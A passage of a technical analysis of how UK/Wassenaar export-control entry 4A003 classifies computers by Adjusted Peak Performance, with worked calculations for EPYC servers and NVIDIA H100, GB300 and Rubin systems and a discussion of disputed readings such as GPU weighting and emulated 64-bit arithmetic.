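| Parts for a cluster, joined at the destination | The entry for each item as shipped | Up to 72, but not 576 |

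Entry 4A003 covers computers and assemblies, so it doesn't normally cover loose chips, however many are shipped together. The exporter looks in Category 3 instead, where the British entry 3A501 sets a limit on total processing performance, summed over the processing units on each chip. However, the heading of 4A003 also covers "specially designed components" for the items in it, so if a maker designed a chip solely for a controlled rack, the exporter still has to consider Category 4.

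**Accelerator boards.** The boards have connectors for the links that join 72 accelerators, and a group of 72 exceeds the limit. On a natural reading, 4A003.c covers even a single board, because the entry depends on what the board was designed for. The exemption for smaller product families would apply if the maker had designed the board only for an eight-accelerator server with no links to other servers.

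If the exporter ships 72 separate servers, each is a complete digital computer, and listing them on one invoice does not make them a single larger one. The exporter calculates the APP of one server, which here is below the limit. But because these servers have connectors for the rack-wide links and each can be replaced as a unit, an official could reasonably call them electronic assemblies designed for aggregation and apply 4A003.c. A cautious exporter would check both that entry and the one for digital computers. A server with only ordinary network ports would not raise this problem.

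A server's general-purpose processors also count if they share memory with the accelerators. The exporter can leave out processors that only handle input, output or peripheral functions, such as a small processor that just moves network traffic.

**A connected rack.** The special links make the rack one computer with 72 accelerators, which puts it above the limit. If only an ordinary network connected the nine servers, the rack would contain nine computers, and the exporter would calculate the APP of each one separately. 4A003.g does not cover the links inside a single computer, because they are internal connections. The argument that they are internal is weaker when an exporter ships the switches for those links on their own.

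The list has no entry for a cluster as such. If the eight racks arrive separately and the customer networks them together, the exporter classifies each rack on its own and the network equipment under 4A003.g or Category 5. The customer might also buy servers from one company and the special links from another, so that neither company exports a rack. Entries 4A003.c and 4A003.g are the main protection here, because they cover equipment designed to be combined, even before anyone combines it.

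### When connected servers count as one computer

Two notes on APP determine which processors an exporter counts together. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 4—Computers* reproduces them in almost the same words as the British list. The exporter must add up the APP of processors that operate simultaneously and share memory, if the group contains processors specially designed to enhance performance by aggregation. The exporter must not add up the APP of processors connected by a local or wide area network, by shared input/output connections or controllers, or by any link implemented in software.

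A local area network lets any number of independent devices communicate directly within an area of moderate size, such as a campus or warehouse. A data-centre network easily fits this definition. Under these notes, 10,000 servers on such a network count as 10,000 separate computers, even if they are all training the same model.

The difficult cases fall between an ordinary network and a single machine. Processors share memory if any of them can reach any memory location through "hardware transmission of cache lines or memory words", with no software mechanism involved. (A cache line is a small block of data that a processor moves in one go.) In many AI racks, one accelerator can read another's memory with the same kind of instruction it uses to read its own. But software has to set up this access first, so an exporter might argue that a software mechanism is involved.

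That argument would also apply to practically every computer with several processors, because an operating system sets up their memory access. A more sensible test is whether software has to handle each transfer. By that test, the 72 accelerators share memory. Network adapters that read another server's memory without interrupting its processor are harder to classify. A program normally sends the adapter a request for each transfer, which is closer to sending a message than to reading memory, and the adapter usually works over a network that the notes exclude anyway.

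In some servers, it is also unclear whether to count the accelerators together. If they can exchange data only through the server's general input/output connections, an exporter has some grounds for counting them separately. The exclusion refers to "I/O shared connections/devices" without explaining which modern connections it means.

American officials had to settle a related question under CTP, which had separate methods for shared and non-shared memory. These suited the machines of the early 1990s, but manufacturers then began selling computers in which a processor reached the memory on its own board faster than the rest. A technical advisory committee agreed to use the non-shared method for these computers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2003 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2004) made this the official interpretation.

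That answer should not be applied to APP. The present notes depend on whether a processor can reach the memory in hardware, regardless of the delay, and the Bureau's interpretation on computers no longer includes the 2004 paragraph. The decision also matters more now, because both CTP methods added the processors, with different reductions, whereas an APP calculation either includes a processor or leaves it out. In the example, the exporter gets a figure for either 72 accelerators or eight, a ninefold difference.

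### What "specially designed" covers

The phrase "specially designed" appears throughout 4A003, but the British list does not define it. On a narrow reading, a board is specially designed for aggregation only if it has no other use. Most accelerator boards would not qualify, because they also work alone. On a broader reading, a board qualifies if it has features meant to combine processors, such as connectors for direct links between accelerators.

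The broader reading fits 4A003.c better, because the entry would cover very little if one board working alone in a workstation were enough to exempt the whole product line. But this reading is inferred from the rule's purpose, and an exporter with a borderline product would do better to ask the licensing authority than to rely on it. The American regulations have their own definition of the term, so an answer from one country may not hold in another.

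The phrase "specially designed" also affects parts that do no computing. A cooling plate that fits only a controlled rack may be a specially designed component of it, while a standard fan that fits hundreds of products almost certainly isn't. Design documents help because they show what the maker intended before anyone had a reason to argue about classification.

### Expansion after export

An exporter classifies equipment as configured at export. Suppose a customer buys a server with four accelerators and four empty slots. The APP calculation covers the processors installed in the server, and four more boards bought later are a separate export. Entry 4A003.c may cover those boards if the full machine would exceed the limit. The entry does not control compatible boards that the customer buys locally or from a country that does not apply it.

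The United States has dealt with upgrades through licence conditions as well as classification. In its 2006 rule on APP, the Bureau of Industry and Security required applications to send high-performance computers to tier 3 countries, or to Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria, to include a security safeguard plan signed by the user. The rule also required a plan for components and assemblies meant to upgrade computers already installed there. Officials could therefore consider the upgraded computer, but only when the exporter applied for a licence.

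A customer may also be able to expand a machine without importing hardware, if the supplier has disabled some of its processors and later sends a code to enable them. Entry 3E225 of the British list controls codes and keys that raise the performance of certain frequency changers to the controlled level, but Category 4 has no equivalent for computers. The APP notes require each contributing processor's theoretical maximum speed, which is a good reason to count disabled processors from the start, but they don't mention processors that the customer can't yet use.

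### Remote use of a computer abroad

Category 4 covers equipment, software and technology, but has no entry for renting out computing time. A company in London could let a customer abroad run programs remotely on a cluster far above 70 WT, and the hardware entries would not apply because no hardware would leave Britain.

Other controls may still apply if the customer downloads controlled software or receives design files for the cluster, since either can be an export. Operating instructions are less likely to be controlled. Entry 4E001 covers technology for the use of a controlled computer only if that technology is "required", and a guide to logging in and submitting a job would hardly qualify.

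If the company instead builds the cluster abroad to rent it out, sending the servers there is an ordinary export, and the licensing authority can consider who will use them or attach conditions. But to restrict a customer who rents a machine that never crosses a border, a government needs a rule about the service or the user, such as a sanction, whatever the machine's APP.

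## Calculating Adjusted Peak Performance

An exporter who knows which processors belong to an item can calculate its APP in a few lines of arithmetic. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide, the manufacturer's published literature usually provides enough information.

### The formula

The list's technical note, which the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department reproduces, uses four quantities for each processor:

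- FPO is the peak number of floating-point additions and multiplications per clock cycle, counting only those on numbers of 64 bits or more.
- t is the length of one cycle, or 1/F, where F is the clock frequency.
- R = FPO/t is the processor's peak rate.
- W is its weight, which is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other.

The exporter multiplies each processor's rate by its weight and adds the results:

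APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

APP is in WT if R is in trillions of operations per second. Data sheets normally give the frequency in gigahertz (billions of cycles per second), so R is easier to calculate as FPO × F/1,000. One of the guide's examples is the AMD Opteron, a server processor of the time, which ran at 2.6 GHz and did two operations per cycle. Its R is 2 × 2.6/1,000 = 0.0052 trillion operations per second, and its APP is 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT.

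For a machine without vector processors, the APP is 0.3 times the 64-bit peak. The 70 WT limit therefore corresponds to about 233 trillion operations per second, or about 78 trillion for a machine made entirely of vector processors. If a data sheet gives a peak for "FP64" or "double precision", an exporter can compare it directly with these figures.

### Finding the operations per cycle

In its instructions for calculating a processor's theoretical speed, AMD warns that operations per cycle are harder to identify than core count or clock speed. The list and the guide settle most doubtful cases.

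The exporter counts only arithmetic operations. Some manufacturers describe a processor as performing three floating-point instructions per cycle when one of the three just loads a number from memory or stores one, and in that case the exporter counts two. The exporter also excludes results that the processor calculates on a guess and then discards. Many processors are pipelined, meaning that they start a new operation before the last one has finished. For these, the exporter uses either the rate once the pipeline is full or the non-pipelined rate, whichever is faster.

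The number of floating-point results per cycle can be a fraction. In Sun's Fire T2000 server, eight cores shared one floating-point unit, and each core could start an addition only once every 26 cycles. The chip therefore produced at most eight results every 26 cycles, or 0.31 per cycle. At 1.2 GHz, its APP was 0.00011 WT, about a fourteenth of a single Opteron core's.

The Bureau's guide counts each core as a processor, however many are on one chip. Its Dell server example mistakenly gives a two-core chip at 2.8 GHz a rate of 0.0056 trillion operations per second, which is the rate of one core. The chip's rate should be 0.0112. Running several threads on each core doesn't raise the calculated rate, because threads help keep the core's arithmetic units busy but don't add more units. If a processor has several operating modes, the exporter uses the one with the highest APP.

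Some machines contain spare processors that take over if another fails. The guide leaves these out of the APP calculation if programs can't use them. Some suppliers also disable part of a machine and enable it later for a fee. If only the manufacturer or its agent can enable that part, the guide says to calculate the APP of the machine as shipped and recalculate it after the upgrade. The guide is American and dates from 2006, and another country's licensing authority could well be stricter.

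Field-programmable gate arrays are chips whose circuits the user can rearrange after delivery, so they have no fixed number of operations per cycle. For a computer called the SRC-7, the guide uses 50 operations per cycle for each of these chips, a figure that came from experiment and that an official can't check from the design alone.

### What counts as a vector processor

A processor gets the higher weight only if it meets every part of the list's definition:

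- It has built-in instructions that perform multiple calculations at once on rows of floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more.
- It has at least two vector functional units, the circuits that carry out those instructions.
- It has at least eight vector registers, the small stores that hold the rows, and each register has room for at least 64 numbers.

Ordinary server processors do not count as vector processors because their registers are too short. Current Intel and AMD server chips have AVX-512 instructions, which work on rows of numbers much as vector instructions do. But an AVX-512 register holds 512 bits, or eight 64-bit numbers, and the definition requires 64 numbers. The guide gave the same answer in 2006 for the shorter multimedia instructions of that period.

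The Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, had 128 vector registers of 64 numbers each, the minimum length. NEC's SX-8 had 64 registers of 256 numbers. Each SX-8 processor could also do two ordinary operations per cycle alongside its eight vector operations. The exporter adds both kinds, each with its own weight, if a program can use them together in practice, and otherwise counts only the larger contribution. According to the guide, keeping all of the SX-8's units busy at once was nearly impossible, so only the eight vector operations count. At 2 GHz, that gives 0.9 × 8 × 2/1,000 = 0.0144 WT.

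### Which processors to add together

Processors count together if they work simultaneously and share memory in hardware, and separately if only a network joins them. Under the list's technical note, the exporter also adds together all processors and accelerators that operate simultaneously on the same die, meaning the same piece of silicon.

The guide classes connections such as Ethernet, InfiniBand, Fibre Channel and PCI as ordinary networks or input/output links. A cluster joined by any of these has the APP of its fastest single server. But under the 2006 rules, if a cluster used a manufacturer's own high-performance network, the exporter had to add up every processor on it.

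The type of interconnect could change the APP about a thousandfold. A Cray XT3 that joined 4,096 Opteron cores at 2.6 GHz with Cray's own network had an APP of 6.39 WT. If the same cores were in four-core servers joined by Ethernet, the APP was 0.00624 WT, the figure for one server.

The XT3 result no longer follows from the text of the list. In 2006 the note had a second branch, which required exporters to add up "multiple memory/processor combinations operating simultaneously utilizing specially designed hardware". The XT3 fell under that branch because each of its processors had its own memory. The text that the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department now publishes has only the branch about shared memory. Under this wording, an exporter would calculate the APP of each part of such a machine separately, unless its processors could read one another's memory in hardware. Using the guide for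 a large machine with a special network could therefore give a figure that is far too high. The entries for assemblies and for equipment that links computers still need checking.

PCI is a harder case because many accelerators plug into a server through its modern version, PCI Express. The guide lists PCI among the connections that do not require adding up performance, which gives an exporter some ground for leaving such an accelerator out. However, in the guide's last example, a hypothetical server has a chip with 64 floating-point engines that assists the main processor, and the exporter adds everything. That chip connects through a specialised bus that works as part of the processor's memory system. So under the guide, the type of connection can determine whether a chip that does most of the arithmetic counts.

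### A two-processor server

A current server without accelerators illustrates how to combine the steps. AMD sells the EPYC 9965, one of its largest server processors, for servers with one or two processors. The data sheet lists 192 cores, a base frequency of 2.25 GHz and a maximum boost frequency of 3.70 GHz.

1. **Operations per cycle.** AMD's launch announcement, in NikKTech's *AMD Launches 5th Gen AMD EPYC CPUs*, says that the chip handles AVX-512 instructions with a full 512-bit data path, so each instruction works on eight 64-bit numbers in one go. Each core has two units that can multiply and add in the same cycle. That makes 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 operations.
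2. **Rate.** At 3.70 GHz, one core does 32 × 3.70/1,000 = 0.1184 trillion operations per second.
3. **Weight.** The registers are too short for a vector processor, so each core contributes 0.3 × 0.1184 = 0.0355 WT.
4. **Sum.** The server has 2 × 192 = 384 cores, and its APP is 13.6 WT.

All 384 cores count because the hardware lets any core access the memory attached to either processor. The rule about a single die would not be enough to count them all, since AMD builds each processor from several dies.

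The choice of frequency makes a large difference. At the base frequency of 2.25 GHz, the same server has an APP of 8.3 WT, about 40% less. The technical note refers only to "processor frequency", which was clear enough when a processor ran at one speed, but modern processors speed up when they have power and cooling to spare. Intel (2025) lists three speeds for its Xeon 6980P: a 2.0 GHz base, 3.2 GHz with all cores boosted, and a 3.9 GHz maximum.

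AMD uses the base frequency when it calculates theoretical speed. An exporter who does the same for APP may get too low a figure. In *AMD Epyc 9005 server CPU*, the German technology site heise online ran 64-bit multiply-adds on three two-processor servers. All three did more operations per second than their calculated peak at the base frequency.

| Processors in the server | Peak at base frequency (trillions per second) | Measured by heise online | Peak at maximum boost | APP at maximum boost |
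|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two EPYC 9965 | 27.6 | 32.8 | 45.5 | 13.6 WT |
| Two EPYC 9755 | 22.1 | 26.3 | 33.6 | 10.1 WT |
| Two Xeon 6980P | 16.4 | 23.6 | 31.9 | 9.6 WT |

The measurements also confirm that the EPYC 9965 can perform 32 operations per cycle. With only 16, its cores would have needed to run at 5.3 GHz to reach the measured speed.

The maximum boost frequency is the safest choice, because the guide describes APP as a "not to exceed" value, which a machine should not be able to beat in a magazine test. The 384 cores would probably never run at 3.70 GHz together, since a processor normally reaches its maximum boost with only a few cores busy. But under the list, the exporter finds each processor's maximum rate before combining them, so it doesn't matter whether they can all reach it at once. If the maximum boost frequency puts a machine just over the limit and a lower speed puts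 it just under, the exporter should ask the licensing authority.

For some products, the manufacturer has already calculated APP. Intel publishes APP figures for its processors and revised the table for its Xeon server chips in September 2026. The exporter still has to add up the processor figures for the whole computer. Intel also gives a figure in GFLOPS (billions of floating-point operations per second), a unit that the American rules introduced for processors in 2007. This figure is unweighted and cannot replace the figure in WT.

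### Comparing the server with the limit

The EPYC server's APP is 13.6 WT, about a fifth of the 70 WT threshold in entry 4A003. A single machine would need eleven of these processors sharing memory to exceed that threshold. Even if an official wrongly treated the cores as vector processors, the result would be 41 WT, still below 70 WT. The server's correct APP is also below 24 WT, the limit for design software and technology.

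The 70 WT limit still appears to be in force. Hong Kong's text included it in July 2025, and neither the Wassenaar Arrangement's statement on the December 2025 plenary nor AEB's summary of the EU update of November 2026 mentions a change to it. Both cover only the main changes, but the University of Liège's newsletter links to the full summary that the Arrangement published with its December 2025 list. The limit would have to fall by about 80% to reach this server.

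New processors will not change this result quickly. AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) announces a generation with up to 256 cores per processor. At the same frequency and number of operations per cycle, two such processors would reach 18.2 WT.

### What the measure was meant to capture

The American officials who chose APP wanted to single out computers suited to large scientific simulations, above all those for designing weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its 2006 rule that the new limit would keep controls on machines like those used for advanced research and simulation by the Defense Department and the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The bureau was also concerned about other weapons. Its 2004 *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* had reminded exporters that they needed a licence for any high-performance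 computer they knew would serve work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, even if it would not otherwise need one.

A simulation of an explosion divides space into many small cells. The computer calculates quantities such as pressure and temperature for each cell, then moves time forward by a tiny step and calculates them again from the results. Rounding errors carry over from step to step, as in a weather simulation.

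Suppose a program starts with a total of 1,000,000 and adds 0.01 to it a million times. The answer should be 1,010,000. In the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers of this size are 0.0625 apart, so each addition rounds back to 1,000,000. In the 64-bit format, the answer is correct to within a ten-thousandth. Programmers can sometimes rearrange a calculation to avoid this problem, but in 2006 it was reasonable to treat 64-bit speed as a sign of how useful a machine would be for such work.

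The higher weight for vector processors also came from how they ran simulations. A simulation applies one formula to many cells in turn, which suits vector instructions, and manufacturers gave vector machines very fast memory to keep the arithmetic units supplied with data. As a result, vector machines ran much closer to their peak speed than ordinary machines did.

Officials had argued for years about how much this mattered. *Survey and Analysis of the National Security High Performance Computing Architectural Requirements*, a survey for the US government, considered whether national security work critically needed vector supercomputers or could be done adequately on machines with ordinary microprocessors. The survey followed a request to the Commerce Department from Cray, which had a commercial interest in the answer.

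The Bureau chose 0.9 after looking at how vector machines performed on important applications and on the Linpack test. It called 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how other machines compared with them over a range of applications. These weights gave a Cray X1E processor more than ten times the APP of an Opteron core, although its peak, at 16 operations per cycle and 1.13 GHz, was only about 3.5 times as high. The three-to-one ratio is an average, and the ratio for any one program could be quite different. The difference in weights matters much less now, because ordinary server processors all get the lower one.

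### What the measure leaves out

Memory speed has no effect on APP, although it often determines how fast a program runs. Each EPYC 9965 has 12 memory channels, which together carry about 614 billion bytes per second at the highest speed in AMD's data sheet. To add two long lists of 64-bit numbers, the processor must read 16 bytes and write 8 for every addition. Memory therefore limits it to about 26 billion additions per second, roughly 0.1% of its peak. Programs that reuse each number many times, as matrix multiplication does, get much closer to the peak. If the buyer fills only one of the 12 channels, the limit for adding lists falls to about 2 billion additions per second, but the APP stays the same.

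The links between processors affect APP only by determining which processors are included in the sum. Every processor in a shared-memory machine counts in full, however long it waits for data from the others, so two machines with the same APP can differ greatly in how much work they can do. CTP, by contrast, reduced the rating of a machine with slow channels.

APP also excludes arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits, although an EPYC core can do twice as many 32-bit operations per cycle as 64-bit ones.

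## What Adjusted Peak Performance says about AI servers

The two-processor EPYC server reaches about a fifth of the 70 WT limit with general-purpose processors alone. AI servers also contain accelerators, and how much these add to the APP depends on how many 64-bit circuits they have. NVIDIA, the American company whose GPUs dominate AI computing, removed nearly all of those circuits from one recent generation and restored many of them in the next, so its systems' APP ratings are only weakly related to their speed at AI work.

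### Three systems, step by step

The DGX H100 is a server with eight H100 GPUs and two Intel Xeon processors. The GB300 NVL72 and the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 are racks, each with 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). Special links let the GPUs in a rack read one another's memory, so each rack counts as one computer in the calculation.

For the GPUs, the manufacturer has already multiplied operations per cycle by clock speed, so the exporter only has to apply the weight. The data sheet for the H100 boards (NVIDIA, 2023) lists a total of 535 trillion 64-bit operations per second for eight GPUs. The company's specifications list 100 trillion for the GB300 rack and 2,400 trillion for the Rubin rack.

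The CPUs take more work:

- **H100 server.** NVIDIA (2024) lists 112 Xeon cores with a maximum speed of 3.80 GHz. Each core can do 32 64-bit operations per cycle.
- **GB300 rack.** The 2,592 cores are Arm's Neoverse V2. Each has four vector units that hold two 64-bit numbers and can multiply and add in one cycle, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 operations. The calculation assumes a clock speed of 3.1 GHz.
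- **Rubin rack.** NVIDIA gives the number of cores, 3,168, but no 64-bit rate for them. The table uses deliberately high values to find the most they could add.

The APP figures in this and later tables are unofficial calculations from the data sheets, with a weight of 0.3 for every processor.

| Step | Eight-GPU H100 server | GB300 rack | Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit peak of the GPUs (trillions per second) | 535 | 100 | 2,400 |
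| GPU contribution, × 0.3 | 160.5 WT | 30.0 WT | 720 WT |
| CPU cores | 112 | 2,592 | 3,168 |
| 64-bit operations per core per cycle | 32 | 16 | 32 at most |
| Clock speed | 3.8 GHz | 3.1 GHz | 4.0 GHz at most |
| 64-bit peak of the CPUs (trillions per second) | 13.6 | 128.6 | 406 at most |
| CPU contribution, × 0.3 | 4.1 WT | 38.6 WT | 122 WT at most |
| **APP** | **164.6 WT** | **68.6 WT** | **720 to 842 WT** |
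| Dense 8-bit speed (thousands of trillions per second) | 16 | 360 | 1,260 |

The H100 server has more than twice the APP that 4A003 allows without a licence, and the Rubin rack has more than ten times as much. The GB300 rack is 1.4 WT below the limit.

More than half of the GB300 rack's APP comes from its CPUs, although the GPUs do nearly all the AI arithmetic. The rack's total is also too close to the limit to rely on. If the CPUs ran at 3.3 GHz instead of 3.1, they would contribute 41.1 WT and bring the total to 71.1 WT, which exceeds the limit. NVIDIA's figure of 100 trillion for the GPUs also looks rounded. An exporter would need exact figures from the company before treating this rack as uncontrolled under 4A003. The software and technology for designing it would need a licence either way, since the limit for those is 24 WT.

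### A stronger AI machine with a lower rating

The GB300 rack does 8-bit arithmetic about 23 times as fast as the H100 server, but its APP is less than half as high, even though the rack has 72 GPUs and the server has eight.

A fairer comparison uses eight GPUs on each side. Eight of the rack's Blackwell Ultra GPUs together have a 64-bit peak of about 11 trillion operations per second and contribute 3.3 WT. Adding the same two Xeons as in the H100 server, which contribute more than all eight GPUs, brings the total to 7.4 WT. The newer server would therefore have 2.5 times the H100 server's 8-bit speed but less than a twentieth of its APP.

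The difference comes from one design decision. Blackwell Ultra's immediate predecessor, Blackwell, still had a lot of 64-bit hardware.

| GPU | 64-bit peak (trillions per second) | Contribution to APP at 0.3 | Dense 8-bit speed (trillions per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 20 WT | 1,979 |
| Blackwell (GB200 rack) | 40 | 12 WT | 5,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300 rack) | 1.4 | 0.4 WT | 5,000 |
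| Rubin | 33 | 10 WT | 17,500 |

NVIDIA gives the GB200 rack a 64-bit peak of 2,880 trillion operations per second. The rack has the same CPUs as its successor, the GB300 rack, and with them included its APP is about 903 WT, 13 times the GB300's. The GB300 is no faster at 8 or 16 bits, but its dense 4-bit rate is 50% higher, at 1,080 thousand trillion operations per second compared with 720 thousand trillion. Many companies now run trained models at 4 bits, so giving up 64-bit speed for 4-bit speed was sensible for a product aimed at AI.

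Blackwell Ultra is an extreme case of a longer trend in which 64-bit speed has grown more slowly than 16-bit speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT, 2026) measured growth from the mid-2000s to 2025. Dense 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while 64-bit speed doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on which GPUs were included. The paper concludes that 64-bit units became a lower priority for NVIDIA.

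Four H100s are enough to exceed 70 WT. Exceeding it with Blackwell Ultra GPUs would take about 168 of them in a single shared-memory machine, not counting the CPUs' contribution.

### Is a GPU a vector processor?

All of these figures use the lower weight. With a weight of 0.9 for the GPUs, the GB300 rack would have an APP of 90 + 38.6 = 128.6 WT, well over the limit. Whether an exporter needs a 4A003 licence for the rack therefore depends on the weight used.

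GPUs resemble vector machines. In an NVIDIA GPU, one instruction goes to many threads at once, each with its own number. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe this as a more flexible descendant of older parallel computer designs.

However, the list's definition also requires each vector register to have room for 64 numbers. An NVIDIA GPU runs its threads in groups of 32. If the registers of all 32 threads count together as one vector register, that register holds 32 numbers, half the required length. The chip has plenty of register space, but no ordinary instruction works on two groups at once. So on the most natural reading, an NVIDIA GPU does not meet the definition because its vector registers are too short, as they are in a server processor with AVX-512, and its weight is 0.3.

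This reasoning depends on a detail that has little to do with how useful the chip is. AMD's data-centre accelerators run threads in groups of 64, and AMD calls their registers vector registers. A strict reader could conclude that these accelerators meet the definition and give them the 0.9 weighting. Two accelerators with the same 64-bit speed would then have APPs that differ by a factor of three.

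The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide is of limited help. Its closest example to a GPU is the hypothetical chip with 64 floating-point engines, which it weights at 0.3. But the guide states that these engines have no vector capability, and whether a GPU has that capability is the point in dispute.

Another approach is to compare how close GPUs and vector machines get to their peak speeds, since this was the reason for vector machines' higher weight. When adding two long lists of 64-bit numbers, an NEC SX-8 processor, with 64 billion bytes per second of memory bandwidth, could reach about 17% of its peak. NVIDIA lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which allows 140 billion additions per second, or about 0.4% of the peak of its ordinary 64-bit units. That is higher than the EPYC processor's 0.1% but far below the vector machine's 17%. This is only one kind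 of program, but the result supports the lower weight for GPUs.

The list defines vectors as one-dimensional arrays, but matrix units multiply two-dimensional blocks, so the 0.9 weight for vector processors does not appear to apply to them. Some people who know GPUs well still use it. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (2024) applies the higher weight to NVIDIA's matrix units because it describes them as vector units, which is defensible in everyday engineering language. An exporter whose system's classification depends on the weight should ask for a ruling.

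### Matrix units and ordinary units

The H100 has two kinds of units for 64-bit arithmetic. Ordinary units work on individual numbers and have a combined peak of 34 trillion operations per second. Matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores, multiply small blocks of numbers and reach 67 trillion.

The technical note gives exporters little basis for counting only the ordinary units, since a 64-bit matrix unit does the additions and multiplications that APP counts. This holds even if many simulations can't use the matrix units, because the rating doesn't depend on how often a program can use them.

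It is less clear whether to add the two rates together. As with the SX-8's two kinds of arithmetic, that depends on whether a program can use both at once in practice. Adding them would raise the GPUs' contribution in the eight-GPU server from 160.5 to about 241 WT, but the server exceeds the limit either way, so its classification would not change.

The choice between the two kinds of unit does matter for a server with four H100s. The ordinary units contribute 40 WT, which is below the limit, and the matrix units contribute 80 WT, which is above it.

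The question mostly doesn't arise for the newer systems, because NVIDIA gives the GB200 and GB300 racks one figure that covers both kinds of unit, and the Rubin specification has a single row for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

### Clock speeds and data sheet editions

GPU data sheets usually give rates at the highest clock speed, but the figures vary between editions. One H100 data sheet (NVIDIA, 2024) lists 30 and 60 trillion operations per second instead of 34 and 67.

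The gap is consistent with a change in clock speed. The H100's ordinary units can do 16,896 64-bit operations per cycle, so a peak of 33.5 trillion operations per second (which NVIDIA rounds to 34) implies a clock speed of 1.98 GHz, and 30 trillion implies about 1.78 GHz. With the lower figures, the eight-GPU server has an APP of 148 WT with matrix units and 76 WT without them. The second figure would drop below 70 WT only if the GPUs ran below about 1.63 GHz. A busy GPU may well slow down to save power, but under the note, APP is calculated from the theoretical maximum.

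AMD (2026) lists APP values for its server CPUs without giving the clock speeds behind them. The value for the 96-core EPYC 9654 is 1.705 WT, which is what the formula gives at the chip's maximum boost of 3.7 GHz with 16 operations per cycle. This supports using the maximum boost clock to calculate APP for the CPUs.

AMD's value for the newer EPYC 9965 doesn't fit that pattern. It is 5.391 WT per processor. A server with two of them would therefore have an APP of 10.8 WT, compared with 13.6 WT if calculated at maximum boost. At 32 operations per cycle, AMD's value corresponds to about 2.9 GHz, which is between the base and boost frequencies. Perhaps AMD used a speed that all the cores can sustain together. Exporters can reasonably start from a published value, but if a machine is within a fifth of the limit, they should find out how the manufacturer calculated that value.

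### Emulated 64-bit arithmetic

A chip without 64-bit circuits can also multiply 64-bit numbers by combining many calculations on shorter numbers. Counting these multiplications toward APP is the disputed reading with the largest consequences, because it could give nearly any fast AI chip a high APP.

A machine that can multiply only small numbers can still work out 23 × 47. It splits the numbers into 20 + 3 and 40 + 7, multiplies each part of one by each part of the other, and adds the four products (800 + 140 + 120 + 21 = 1,081). The first version of the Ozaki scheme, which Ozaki and colleagues proposed in 2012, does the same with matrices. It splits each matrix into slices made of numbers with fewer digits, multiplies the slices and adds up the results.

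The second version uses remainders. Dividing 23 and 47 by 9 leaves 5 and 2, whose product is 10, which leaves 1 when divided by 9. Dividing them by 11 leaves 1 and 3, whose product is 3. Dividing them by 13 leaves 10 and 8, whose product is 80, which leaves 2 when divided by 13. The only number below 9 × 11 × 13 = 1,287 that leaves remainders of 1, 3 and 2 is 1,081. This method needed three small multiplications instead of four.

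The saving grows with the length of the numbers. According to *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026), the first version needs seven or eight 8-bit slices per matrix for full 64-bit accuracy when the numbers vary widely in size. That means up to 64 matrix multiplications, although a program can skip some. The second version needs 15 or 16 multiplications.

Mukunoki (2025) notes in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* that emulation has already run faster than native 64-bit arithmetic on GPUs with fast 8-bit integer units. Chip makers have since moved towards 8-bit floating-point units, and the GB300 rack has a thirtieth of the GB200 rack's 8-bit integer speed. Mukunoki therefore adapted the method to floating-point units. Some steps outside the matrix multiplications normally still use 64-bit hardware, and Mukunoki replaced those with integer arithmetic. The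 resulting method, tested on an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, uses no 64-bit floating-point instructions.

*Ozaki 2.5* (2026) calculates that a Blackwell Ultra GPU could perform at most 135 trillion emulated 64-bit operations per second, compared with about 1.4 trillion native ones. This ceiling comes from a model of the chip, and a working program might fall well short of it. NVIDIA itself has advertised an emulated rate for Rubin. A table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists 200 trillion operations per second per GPU for 64-bit matrix multiplication and 33 trillion for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's current page for the rack gives only the ordinary rate.

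If these rates count, the GB300 rack has an APP of about 2,950 WT instead of 68.6 WT, and the Rubin rack at least 4,320 WT.

The Bureau's guide offers some support for counting emulated 64-bit operations. It describes the relevant rate as the "effective (i.e. visible to the programmer) rate at which results are produced", and excludes intermediate results. A programmer who calls an emulation library sees only the 64-bit results, so the 8-bit products used to compute them are intermediate. The guide also accepted a fractional rate for the Fire T2000 and an experimental one for the SRC-7's reconfigurable chips.

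The case against counting emulated 64-bit arithmetic is stronger. Any programmable processor can emulate it given enough time, as personal computers without floating-point hardware did in the 1980s. If emulation counted, hardly any processor would qualify for the zero rate that the note gives to those without 64-bit arithmetic. The guide also requires a rating that is independent of software. An emulated rate depends on the library, the size of the matrices and the accuracy the user wants, so a better library could push a machine over the limit without any change to its hardware.

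The rearrangeable chip is a weak precedent for counting emulation, because programming it creates actual 64-bit circuits, so the rule is better read as excluding emulation. But no authority appears to have ruled on this, and an official who sees an advertised rate of 200 trillion might not accept an APP based on 33 trillion without an explanation.

### Which choices change the outcome

The next table repeats the calculation under each reading. It assumes the four-GPU server has the same two Xeons as the eight-GPU one. It leaves out Rubin's CPUs because they can't change the result.

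| Reading | Four H100s | Eight H100s | GB300 rack | Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 64-bit units only, weight 0.3 | 44 WT | 85 WT | 69 WT | 720 WT |
| Matrix units included, weight 0.3 | 85 WT | 165 WT | 69 WT | 720 WT |
| The same, without the CPUs | 80 WT | 161 WT | 30 WT | 720 WT |
| Ordinary units only, GPUs at 0.9 | 125 WT | 245 WT | 129 WT | 2,160 WT |
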